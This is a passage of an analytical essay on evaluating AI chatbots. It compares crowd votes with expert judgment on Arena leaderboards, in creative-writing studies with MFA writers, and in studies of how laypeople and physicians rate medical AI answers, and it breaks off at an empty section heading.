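Arena has tried to get closer to expert evaluation by selecting prompts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) sets out seven criteria, including whether a prompt is specific, requires knowledge of a field, and has several parts or levels of reasoning. An AI model checks each prompt against these criteria. About a third of all prompts fall into the Hard category.

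In November 2025 the platform added Arena Expert, which keeps only 5.5% of prompts. According to the changelog, prompts are selected for depth of reasoning and specificity. "How long do I boil green beans?" would surely be excluded. "How should I adjust the pressure and time for pint jars of green beans at 1,500 meters, and what temperature must the center of the jar reach?" would have a good chance of being included. But a prompt is not a reliable sign of its author's expertise, since a food scientist could type the short question and a student could copy the long one from an exam.

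At the same time the platform sorted all its prompts by occupational field and introduced eight more leaderboards:

- software and IT services
- writing, literature and language
- life, physical and social science
- entertainment, sports and media
- business, management and financial operations
- mathematical
- legal and government
- medicine and healthcare

The Expert ranking can differ greatly from the general one. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the two for 139 AI models, using data from December 1, 2025 with style control. The most striking pair is Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1.

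| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Gap | Grok leads by 5 | Opus leads by 105 |
| Predicted win rate for Opus | 49.3% | 64.7% |

Grok and Opus are practically tied on general prompts, where Grok is expected to win 507 of 1,000 battles. On expert prompts, Opus is expected to win 647 of 1,000. A company choosing a chatbot for casual use could pick either, but one whose staff ask difficult technical questions would have a clear reason to choose Opus.

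Harder prompts often spread AI models further apart, but that alone can't explain this result, because it would have increased Grok's small lead. Noise is a more serious concern. The expert category has only 5.5% of the votes, which makes its margins of error about four times as wide, and Opus 4.5 had joined the leaderboard only five days earlier. But even with as few as 300 direct votes between the two models, the margin of error would be about 41 points, so the 105-point lead is probably real.

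### Harder prompts or better-informed voters?

Arena's descriptions of the Expert category differ on whose judgment it represents. In *Studying the Frontier*, LMArena wrote that the category includes only the hardest prompts "from expert users", and it described the results as showing how models perform "with experts vs general users". An Arena help page from March 2026 mentions "prompts created by expert contributors". According to the changelog, however, the platform selects prompts by their content, and the procedure doesn't take into account a user's degree, license or job.

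Votes in the Expert category still count as crowd votes under the definitions used here. Some of the voters are surely specialists, because specialists ask specialized questions, but nobody knows how many.

The difference matters for interpreting the jump from 49% to 65%, because moving from the general leaderboard to the Expert one changes the prompts and probably also the voters. The two extreme cases below show what Opus's win rate would look like if only the prompts mattered and if only the voters did.

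| Voters and prompts | Only prompts matter | Only voters matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voters, general prompts | 49% | 49% |
| Ordinary voters, expert prompts | 65% | 49% |
| Specialists, general prompts | 49% | 65% |
| Specialists, expert prompts | 65% | 65% |

Arena's two leaderboards correspond at best to the first and last rows, which are the same in both columns. Distinguishing between the explanations requires data for the middle rows, in which ordinary voters judge answers to expert prompts or specialists judge answers to everyday ones.

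Some evidence suggests that prompts matter on their own. In the small experiment by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4's lead over a weaker model varied widely by topic even though the same AI model judged every answer. The results for "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, also suggest this, because extra reasoning should help with harder questions whoever is voting. LMArena found that these models' median score was 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models' median was 9 points lower. Opus 4.5 is an exception, gaining 85 points without thinking and only 52 with it.

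When Arena tested video generators on the chat service Discord, other people could vote on the same pair of videos as the person who had written the prompt. Arena published one ranking from all the votes and another from the prompt authors' votes alone. If the voters had included professional filmmakers, this setup would have shown how their choices differed from other people's on identical videos. In March 2026 Arena limited voting to prompt authors and dropped the separate ranking.

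### Scale's Showdown

Scale, a company that pays people to produce and check data for AI developers, has information about its voters that Arena lacks. Its contributors get free access to the leading AI models through a chat application, for work or private use. The application occasionally shows them two answers and lets them pick the better one or decline. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, used an AI model to assign the latest job title on each contributor's résumé to one of 12 professions.

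Data from Scale's application suggest that an occupational category built from prompts would consist mostly of votes from people outside the occupation. Healthcare professionals wrote only 11% of the health prompts, and legal professionals wrote under 4% of the legal ones. Even on the treatment of severe psychiatric disorders, the health topic with the highest share of professionals, non-professionals wrote about three quarters of the prompts. Scale's paid contributors may differ from Arena's visitors, but the difference would have to be very large for doctors to be a majority of the voters in Arena's medical category.

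Selecting difficult health prompts may raise the share written by medical professionals while still leaving them in the minority. Gu and colleagues classified 61.2% of professionals' health prompts as highly difficult. If the figure for everyone else were 25%, professionals would have written about 23% of the difficult health prompts, twice their share of all health prompts.

The researchers also tested whether profession affects which AI model people prefer. They added the voter's profession to a regression that included style control and measured how much better it predicted votes. If profession made no difference, their measure of improvement would be about 209, give or take 40. It was 393, and it fell to 305 after they also controlled for the topic of the prompt. Roughly half of the apparent effect of profession therefore came from professions asking about different topics.

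This is better evidence than Arena's that the voter matters, but it isn't conclusive. The test shows that an effect exists but not how large it is, and two prompts on the same broad topic can be very different. Among the technology prompts, software engineers and other technology professionals wrote half of those about managing large server systems but only 22% of those about spreadsheets.

The same problem affects the most detailed comparison in the study, which covers 32,535 battles over coding tasks. All four versions of Claude 4.5 scored higher with software engineers than with other people. Engineers may notice flaws that others miss, or Claude may be better at the kind of coding that engineers ask for. Since each voter judged answers to their own prompt, the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

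A job title is also only a rough guide to what someone knows. An engineer who builds websites may know very little about programming medical devices, and some people know a lot about subjects that aren't on their résumés. MedArena, a platform for medical questions, is stricter and admits only clinicians.

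## Creative writing: trained writers and general readers

The Arena and Scale data don't show whether specialists want different things from other people, because each voter judged answers to their own prompt. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided this problem by giving the same pairs of literary passages to trained writers and general readers. The two groups had opposite preferences on writing quality.

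### Who wrote and who judged

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American programs for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. For each passage, a writer imitated a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Junot Díaz, in up to 450 words. Writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and the summary of a real passage that they had to write anew. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, producing 150 human passages.

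GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and each wrote one passage per author. The researchers paired every human passage with one AI passage on the same content. For a second round, they fine-tuned (further trained) 30 versions of GPT-4o, each on the complete books of one living author. Each version wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human imitations of that author, for another 90 pairs.

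The same 28 writers then served as judges, though never of their own work, along with 516 college-educated crowd workers from the United States and Britain. No judge was told which passage came from a machine. For one question, the judges chose the passage that was better written. For the other, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that came closer to its style and voice.

Three trained readers judged each pair on each question, as did 19 general readers in the first round and 21 in the second. Trained readers made 1,440 judgments and general readers made 9,480, for a total of 10,920. Everyone had to justify each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers screened for people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or let an AI write their reasons.

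### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI passage in 75 of 100 pairs, its odds are 75/25, or 3, and the odds of the human passage are 25/75, or 1/3. The odds ratio is the AI passage's odds divided by the human passage's odds, which is 9. A ratio above 1 means readers chose the AI passage more often, a ratio below 1 means they chose the human passage more often, and 1 is an even split.

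An odds ratio calculated this way makes a preference look bigger than it is. Readers in the example chose the AI passage three times as often as the human one, not nine times. The square root of the ratio gives the more intuitive number. These are the results for the prompted models, with the average share of choices that went to the AI:

| Question | Trained readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | Chose AI |
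|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |

Trained readers chose the human passage about two and a half times as often as the AI passage. The paper overstates this by describing their ratios as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing. Their preference is still strong, equal to a lead of about 170 points on the rating scale for writing quality. General readers put the AI about 50 points ahead on the same pairs. Their preference on quality is too consistent to be chance, though their even split on style could be.

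Only 450 of the 3,300 quality judgments in the first round came from trained readers, so pooling the votes would have hidden their disagreement with general readers. In the pooled count, the AI wins 53% of the time.

The two groups also judged the AI models differently. Trained readers chose Claude's passage over the human one 43% of the time, and GPT-4o's only 19% of the time. General readers chose GPT-4o's 62% of the time and Claude's 60%. Converted to ratings, Claude leads GPT-4o by about 200 points with trained readers and trails it by about 18 with general readers. This comparison is indirect, since the models were compared with different human passages and never with each other. Still, a developer choosing between these two models for a fiction app would find a clear preference among trained readers and almost none among general readers.

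All three models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how well AI writes now and more useful as evidence about the judges.

### Random error or varied taste?

Trained readers agreed with each other far more than general readers did. On the prompted models, kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality among trained readers, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 among general readers. On quality, two trained readers chose the same passage about 77% of the time, when chance would give 60%, and two general readers did so about 55% of the time, when chance would give 51%.

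Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among general readers to diverse tastes. Kappa doesn't distinguish diverse tastes from random clicking, because a reader who flips a coin and a reader with firm, unusual tastes both disagree with other readers about half the time.

Random clicking alone would not have produced a 57% preference for AI. Agreement among general readers also rose when the difference between the passages was easier to see, reaching a kappa of 0.26 when they compared the fine-tuned passages with the author's original. Some of these readers may well have been careless, but the data don't show how many. The study did not test this directly by showing people the same pair again a few weeks later. Readers with a real preference would mostly have repeated their choice, unlike those who had guessed.

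For a ranking, the cause matters less than one might think, because 19 general readers judged each pair. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable an average is from how well single judges agree:

reliability of *n* judges = *n* × agreement ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × agreement)

With kappa as a rough measure of agreement, the estimated reliability of a panel's combined judgment is 0.68 for three trained readers (3 × 0.41 ÷ 1.82) and 0.62 for nineteen general readers (19 × 0.08 ÷ 2.44). A new panel of either kind would therefore reproduce the first panel's results about equally well. The general readers' verdict still differed from the trained readers' after their noise had largely averaged out, so adding more general readers would not have closed the gap.

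### Training a model on one author's books

To fine-tune GPT-4o, the researchers bought the authors' e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage, then trained the model to turn the description back into the author's words. They left out the passage that the human writers had imitated. The results changed sharply:

| Question | Trained readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | Chose AI |
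|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Writing quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

Trained readers chose the prompted GPT-4o's passage on quality in 19% of pairs and the fine-tuned model's passage in 58%. Among general readers, the share rose from 62% to 70%. The gap between the groups narrowed from 43 points to 12 because the preference for AI passages rose much more among trained readers.

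The comparison favored the machine in one respect. Fine-tuned models sometimes produce clumsy or ungrammatical sentences, so the researchers had the ordinary GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrasing in the machine's passages before anyone judged them. They don't mention a similar edit of the human passages. The human writers were also paid to imitate someone else's voice, which is probably not how they do their best work.

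The paper's results for individual authors should also be interpreted cautiously. The fine-tuned AI won on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but only nine of the 72 judgments per author came from trained readers, so those wins mostly show what general readers liked.

### Did the gap disappear?

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report a much larger change in the gap between trained and general readers. Three trained readers and five general readers judged each pair of passages, and a majority vote decided each group's preference. With prompted models, the trained majority preferred the human passage on quality in 82.7% of pairs and the general majority in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant. On style, the gap fell from 19.3 points to about one.

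Both papers describe the same 28 writers, the same 50 authors, and the same numbers of pairs, so the second is not a separate experiment that confirms the first. They also give the same ethics approval number, report matching kappas for the trained readers, and reprint some of the same readers' comments word for word. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call the other paper contemporaneous work on a larger dataset. The main difference is in the general readers, who number 131 in one paper and 516 in the other. Neither paper says whether the 131 are among the 516.

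Here are the two sets of results on writing quality side by side, as the share of pairs or choices that went to the AI:

| | Trained readers | General readers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes, prompted | 17.3% | 56.0% | 38.7 points |
| Majority votes, fine-tuned | 62.2% | 68.9% | 6.7 points |
| Single choices, prompted | 27% | 57% | 30 points |
| Single choices, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 12 points |

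Majority votes exaggerate the preferences of a group whose members mostly agree. If two of three trained readers prefer the human passage in every pair, the human passages get 67% of the single choices but win 100% of the majority votes. This helps explain why the first gap is larger in the majority votes than in the single choices.

The second gap of 6.7 points amounts to only six pairs, partly because the sample has just 90, and its margin of error is about 14 points either way. With 516 general readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues found a gap of 12 points that was very unlikely to be due to chance. They added this test of the difference between groups after registering their study plan, but the result is strong enough that this is only a small worry. Fine-tuning shrank the disagreement by more than half but did not remove it.

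### What the trained readers had noticed

A passage in the style of Tony Tulathimutte, an American satirist, illustrates the change. A man named Kant comes out to everyone he knows by email and gets a disappointingly mild response. In prompted GPT-4o's version, the following weeks stretch out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and the email's possible subject lines are like tarot cards. All three trained readers preferred the human version. Two singled out the spaghetti simile, two objected to the tarot cards, and one complained that the ending explained what the paragraph had already shown.

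The fine-tuned version was ruder, funnier and full of internet slang. All three trained readers preferred it to the same human passage and praised its narrative voice. A general reader comparing the same two passages found the AI's "hard to grasp at first" and preferred the human writer's simple language.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found this pattern across the written reasons. General readers often said that a passage flowed well, was better organized or was easier to follow. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for general readers, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's perspective and what the imagery contributed, and they penalized repetition and overwriting.

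Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to measure these cues with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, trained readers were much less likely to choose a passage with a high detection score, while general readers did not mark such passages down. This result explains little, because Pangram scored most human passages near 0 and most prompted AI passages near 1, so the score gives nearly the same information as knowing who wrote the passage.

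Their analysis of clichés is more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, and the researchers kept only those that two of them independently confirmed. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the figure for clichés fell to 1.3%, and the true value could be zero. Clichés were therefore one cue, but the three features leave about three quarters of the link unexplained. Some of the rest may come from the over-explaining and missing voice that the readers described, which are harder to count.

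Trained readers may also have marked down the prompted passages because they recognized them as AI, though Claude's results count against this explanation for the reversal. If it were right, fine-tuning only made the AI passages harder to recognize. The readers had written the human passages themselves, and several said in later interviews that they had thought they could spot AI writing. One admitted that "you want to always be picking the person". But Pangram must have flagged at least 45 of Claude's 50 prompted passages as AI, and trained readers still chose them nearly as often as the human ones. If these readers were punishing anything that looked like AI, Claude should have done about as badly as GPT-4o. Their complaints about particular lines also suggest that they were reacting to the writing.

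### Which features each group weighs

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to quantify readers' tastes. They collected 1,471 stories by humans and AI from five earlier studies, with ratings from 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story. For each reader, they trained a program to predict from these features which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then sorted the readers into two groups based on how heavily each reader's program relied on each feature.

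The sorting put most lay readers in one group and most critics and professional writers in the other, although it used no information about the readers' backgrounds. It split creative writing students between the two groups.

| Group | Features with high weight | What the group tended to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly lay readers | Sentence length, nesting of clauses, readability | Longer, more layered sentences with fewer long words |
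| Mostly critics and writers | Range of themes, variation in sentence length, variety of rhetorical devices, emotional tone | More themes, a less cheerful and more changeable tone, less similarity between neighboring sentences |

Both groups gave similar weight to how predictable the wording was. The paper's finding that lay readers also preferred a rich vocabulary looks like a calculation error. The vocabulary score is a word count divided by another count, so it can't be negative, yet in one study it averaged −646 for the human stories and −239 for the AI ones.

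The second row of the table fits the trained readers in the Tulathimutte example, who disliked prose that spelled everything out. The first row fits the general readers less well. They asked for easy reading, but one complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the groups read different stories. The business students read film synopses of about 80 words, some from public film databases and some from a small AI model, and preferred the AI's 58% of the time. One panel of critics preferred GPT-4 to the novelist Patricio Pron 13% of the time, and another panel preferred AI stories to fiction from *The New Yorker* 2% of the time. These differences could reflect the much stronger human writing as well as the readers' expertise. The weights have the same problem, because a feature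 can influence a reader's choices only if it varies among the stories they read.

Marco and colleagues give a plausible description of what each group looks for. The experiment with the MFA writers is better evidence that the groups differ at all, because both groups in that experiment judged the same passages.

### Whose judgment counts?

One view is that trained readers judge the quality of writing better. Chakrabarty and Dhillon lean this way, concluding that the results show the importance of recruiting experts for complex, subjective tasks. The other view is that literary value depends on the reader. Marco and colleagues argue that differences between readers are meaningful, and that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

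The case for trained judgment is strongest on style, so trained readers are probably the better choice for judging whether a passage sounds like a particular author. Style comparisons had something close to a right answer because readers could see the author's original. A model trained on all of an author's books should also imitate that author better than one that has seen 20 samples. This gives a rough test of the judges, although the second round covered fewer authors. Trained readers' preference for GPT-4o on style rose from 32% to 74%, a larger shift than general readers' rise from 53% to 80%. Trained readers also agreed with each other much more than general readers did about which imitation was closer.

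Judgments of quality have no original to check against, and the trained readers' agreement is limited evidence because people who learned to write in similar programs may share a taste as well as a skill. One of the writers said that MFA students arrive having read the same books, and another compared the programs' "homogenizing impulse" to that of AI. A shared preference for restraint and against explanation would produce high kappas whether or not it made the writing better. The trained readers did not simply favor human writing, since they preferred the AI passages when these came from fine-tuned models. But that switch could equally reflect good judgment or a shared taste that the fine-tuned models happened to match.

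Some of the writers lost confidence in their standards once they learned what they had chosen. One worried about having looked "primarily for just readability", which is what general readers are assumed to do. These reactions followed an unpleasant surprise and are weak evidence, but they suggest that the two groups differ less than their average scores indicate.

The argument for the opposite position is that most fiction is for people without an MFA. If they enjoy a passage more, it is hard to say what mistake they have made, since clichéd writing does not endanger them. Their preference also has some support outside the study. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's, although people who take such a quiz are not a random sample.

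But the study is a poor measure of what readers value. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked people to judge quality by considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and two of those three are close to what general readers said they liked. They did not ask which passage people enjoyed more or would keep reading. They describe the general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, but recruited them for their education, nationality and record on a crowdsourcing site, not for reading fiction. The passages were also very short, and a reader who doesn't mind one overwritten phrase in 450 words may still give up on a novel that has one on every page.

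If value depends on the reader, the low agreement among general readers is a problem for this position too. With a kappa of 0.08, they have hardly any common taste for a single score to represent. The 57% preference for AI is a real average, but it helps very little in predicting what any particular reader will like. Anyone who takes this position seriously has reason to find out which readers prefer which writing, and to favor separate rankings for groups with different tastes.

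The data therefore support giving trained readers more weight on style, but they do not establish who is right about quality. A literary magazine choosing an AI model to help its editors would have good reason to follow the trained readers, while a company that generates stories for commuters would have good reason to follow its customers, preferably after letting them read more than a page. Showing general readers the trained readers' objections and asking them to choose again would also help. If many changed their minds, they had missed something they cared about; if they kept their original preferences, the disagreement would be a matter of taste.

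## Medical answers: patients, laypeople and physicians

Unlike a clichéd story, a medical answer can harm the person who prefers it, for instance by naming the wrong illness or dose. Physicians therefore have a stronger case for overruling crowd preferences on medical answers than trained writers have on fiction. But layout, length and knowing that an AI wrote the answer also influence physicians' judgments.

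### Laypeople and inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether laypeople notice when medical advice is poor. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four practicing physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes" worth three points, "maybe" two and "no" one. Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points (56%) counted as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy.

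The researchers selected 30 AI answers of each kind and 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. They then ran three experiments with 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written the answer. They were right about half the time for every kind of answer, yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5.

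In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without being told anything about the source:

| Rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

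Most worryingly, laypeople accepted 87% of the answers that physicians had doubted. They rated the more accurate AI answers slightly higher, but with only 30 answers of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

However, a "low accuracy" answer was not always wrong. An answer that got one "yes" and three "maybes" scored nine points, which put it in that group. A layperson who called it valid was less cautious than the physicians, but had not necessarily believed something false.

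The physicians who assigned the labels also seem to have known that they were rating an AI. Three of them later rated the HealthTap doctors' answers too, knowing which answers came from the AI, and gave the AI's answers much lower scores for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference. The comparison isn't perfect because the two groups were different people, but distrust of AI may account for some of the 44%.

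The laypeople may also have preferred AI over doctors more for its writing than for its medical content. HealthTap's doctors seem to have typed in a hurry, and one reply about taping a football player's fingers is full of typos. Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score, but those measures don't detect muddled sentences. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 replied in one tidy sentence that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer is easier to read, and someone who has never heard of the condition can't tell that it is much less useful.

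In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help, regardless of who had written them. The labels mostly made little difference, but participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. Since physicians had a similar bias, it makes sense to hide the source from both groups.

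The share of inaccurate answers in this study is no guide to current models, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and its answers averaged just over 40 words. Shekar and colleagues expect the misplaced trust to persist, because newer models still produce made-up claims. That is plausible, and a fluent model's errors may be even harder to spot. But trusting an AI is less of a mistake when its answers are usually right.

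These participants only imagined being patients, but Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, interviewed 21 people in China who had lived with type 2 diabetes for eight years on average. The patients rated AI 9.05 out of 10 for convenience but only 5.10 for psychological support. Separately, seven endocrinologists (specialists in diabetes and other hormone disorders) scored four AI models' answers to typical patient questions. Both groups found emotional support weak and wanted advice more tailored to the individual. The endocrinologists also gave low marks for reasoning about medication, while patients asked about drugs without realizing that other illnesses or medicines could change the answer. The patients did not score the same answers, so the study can't show how often the two groups would disagree.

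### Ten laypeople and five physicians

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used newer models and showed both groups the same answers. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answered 30 questions from a Reddit medical advice forum. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote them. The physicians gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency, but the laypeople liked all three models about equally. Physicians flagged an invented fact in only one of 450 ratings, which suggests that AI answers have improved a lot since GPT-3.

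Physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. Answers can be equally easy to read and still differ in accuracy, so these ratings don't show that laypeople are unable to tell good medical answers from mediocre ones.

The sample is also very small. The laypeople averaged about 25 years old, half were studying for a bachelor's degree, and nine of the ten lived in Europe. Most of the physicians were still training in their specialties. The researchers also capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, which may have lowered its scores for completeness.

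Afolabi and colleagues report that laypeople had more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete. If true, this would be a problem for anyone who trains an AI on lay votes. But with five physician ratings, three lay ratings and three models, there are 45 possible correlations between the two groups' ratings. About two would look significant by chance even if the groups' ratings were unrelated, and the paper singles out three. The study is a good reason to run a larger one, but it provides very little evidence about laypeople in general.

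### Persuasive explanations of wrong diagnoses

A much larger experiment shows how persuasive text can push many laypeople toward the same mistake. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI's explanations affected skin diagnoses by 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the laypeople decided whether a picture showed a melanoma or a mole. The physicians, along with 320 medical students, chose among four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis with one of four kinds of explanation, such as a written rationale from a language model.

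*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. No other kind of explanation had such large effects in either direction. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis.

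If both figures are percentage points, written explanations help laypeople on balance when the AI is right more than 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). This fits Zewe's report in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that AI help generally made both groups more accurate.

For a vote, though, the average matters less than which cases people get wrong. Suppose 60% of laypeople would diagnose a certain picture correctly on their own, and a persuasive wrong explanation lowers this to 39%. Since everyone has read the same explanation, a majority vote of a thousand laypeople would go from almost always right to almost always wrong.

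The laypeople and physicians had different diagnoses to make, so the contrast between them is less clear than it looks. The medical students are a better comparison because they had the same task as the physicians. The students deferred to wrong advice more often than the physicians did, which suggests that clinical experience protects against this in a way that some medical knowledge alone does not.

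Even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its diagnosis before making their own, especially if it came with a written explanation. This matters for expert panels because judges in an ordinary pairwise comparison read both answers straight away. Asking physicians to write down their own answer first would take longer but might help them catch more errors.

### Residents, fellows and consultants

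Like students and physicians, junior and senior specialists may differ. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, compared three grades of eye doctor: residents, who are training in the specialty; fellows, who are training further in a narrower field; and consultants, who are senior specialists. Five ophthalmologists wrote 100 cases with a reference answer to each. AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, also answered the cases in prose. One doctor of each grade then compared the two answers to every case without being told who had written them.

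| Grade | Average experience | Preferred the AI's answer | AI's lead in rating points | Own first diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 4.3 years | 67% | 123 | 90% |
| Fellows | 8.3 years | 55% | 35 | 78% |
| Consultants | 14.6 years | 36% | −100 | 83% |

Together the doctors preferred the AI in 52.7% of comparisons, which looks like a near tie, but a panel of only residents would have clearly favored the AI and one of only consultants the human. All of the doctors judged the same 100 cases, and all would ordinarily count as experts.

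The last column gives some reason to doubt that the consultants saw flaws the residents missed. Each doctor made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and the residents were right most often. The gaps between grades are small enough that chance may explain much of them, but the consultants clearly weren't better at these cases. Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents see a wide range of eye problems and are closer to their exams, while senior doctors often work in a narrow field.

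Residents and consultants may have wanted different things from an answer. AMIE wrote comprehensive answers, which residents tended to like, while consultants preferred the more focused human ones. Several doctors complained that the AI suggested too many tests and treatments. A resident on a night shift may be glad of a long list that prevents an oversight, but a consultant who already knows the list has to search it for the item that matters.

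The result also depended on the scoring method. After choosing, the same doctors graded both answers with a rubric, and the AI's answers scored higher on all five criteria. They got full marks for choice of tests in 88.7% of ratings, compared with 56.0% for the human answers. But full marks required a "comprehensive" set of tests, so the rubric rewarded the thoroughness that some of the doctors disliked. The rubric scores alone don't show that consultants usually preferred the human answer.

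The study's main weakness is that it had only three doctors in each grade. If two consultants had each chosen the AI half the time and the third had chosen it 8% of the time, their average would also be 36%. The doctors had also seen an earlier, bullet-point version of AMIE's answer to each case, so they may have recognized its content. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The pattern is plausible but needs to be tested with more doctors in each grade.

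### MedArena

MedArena has a larger and more varied panel. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform as a clinician-only counterpart to Arena. American clinicians log in through Doximity, a professional network that verifies their licenses, or enter their official healthcare provider number. Clinicians from other countries submit credentials that nobody verifies. As on Arena, users vote on answers to their own questions.

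By November 1, 2025, 357 users had cast 1,571 votes on 12 AI models. More than 84% of those who gave their credentials were physicians, and 62% of the clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience. The top three models were Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is out of date.

It is hard to keep experts voting. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) reported more than 1,200 votes by April 23, less than two months after the launch. Fewer than 400 more came in over the next six months. Twelve models make 66 possible pairs, so there were only about 24 votes per pair, too few to tell similar models apart.

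Clinicians left 153 optional comments explaining their votes. About a third of these comments addressed depth and detail, and about a fifth addressed accuracy. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the comments addressed clarity and presentation.

Doctors may still care about accuracy at least as much as detail, since accuracy can't decide between two correct answers. An AI model also sorted each comment into a single category, so a remark about both detail and accuracy counted toward only one of them, and more than 90% of votes had no comment. The comments about accuracy were the most thorough. For example, one user pointed out that a model had described a balloon-shaped structure in a microscope image, when the image showed a typical sign of Alzheimer's disease.

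The votes themselves are better evidence that clinicians respond to presentation. Wu and colleagues applied Arena's style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had about 1.88 times the odds of winning, equivalent to a lead of 110 points. Lists made an answer less likely to win. Length, headings and citations had no clear effect after adjusting for the other factors.

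Wu and colleagues conclude that style hardly affects the ranking, because the ratings with and without style control have a correlation of 0.96. But the gaps between models changed more than one would expect from that correlation. Controlling for style reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 257 points to 161, and its predicted win rate from 81% to 72%. More than a third of the lead was therefore associated with style, though the exact share is uncertain because each rating has a margin of error of around 50 points.

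Short reading time is a likely explanation. The median winning answer had 4,386 characters and the median losing answer had 3,804, roughly 1,300 words together. Reading both would take about five minutes, but the median clinician voted after 55 seconds. Most clinicians must have skimmed, and bold text helps people skim. Bold text may also be useful in itself, for instance if it marks the dose a doctor is looking for.

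Formatting clearly influences clinicians, but MedArena can't show whether it influences them more or less than the public, because no laypeople voted on the same answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too many votes.

A medical license, like the job titles in Scale's data, doesn't make someone an expert on their own question. A family doctor who asks about a rare blood disease is probably asking because they don't know the answer.

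### Two physician evaluations with opposite winners

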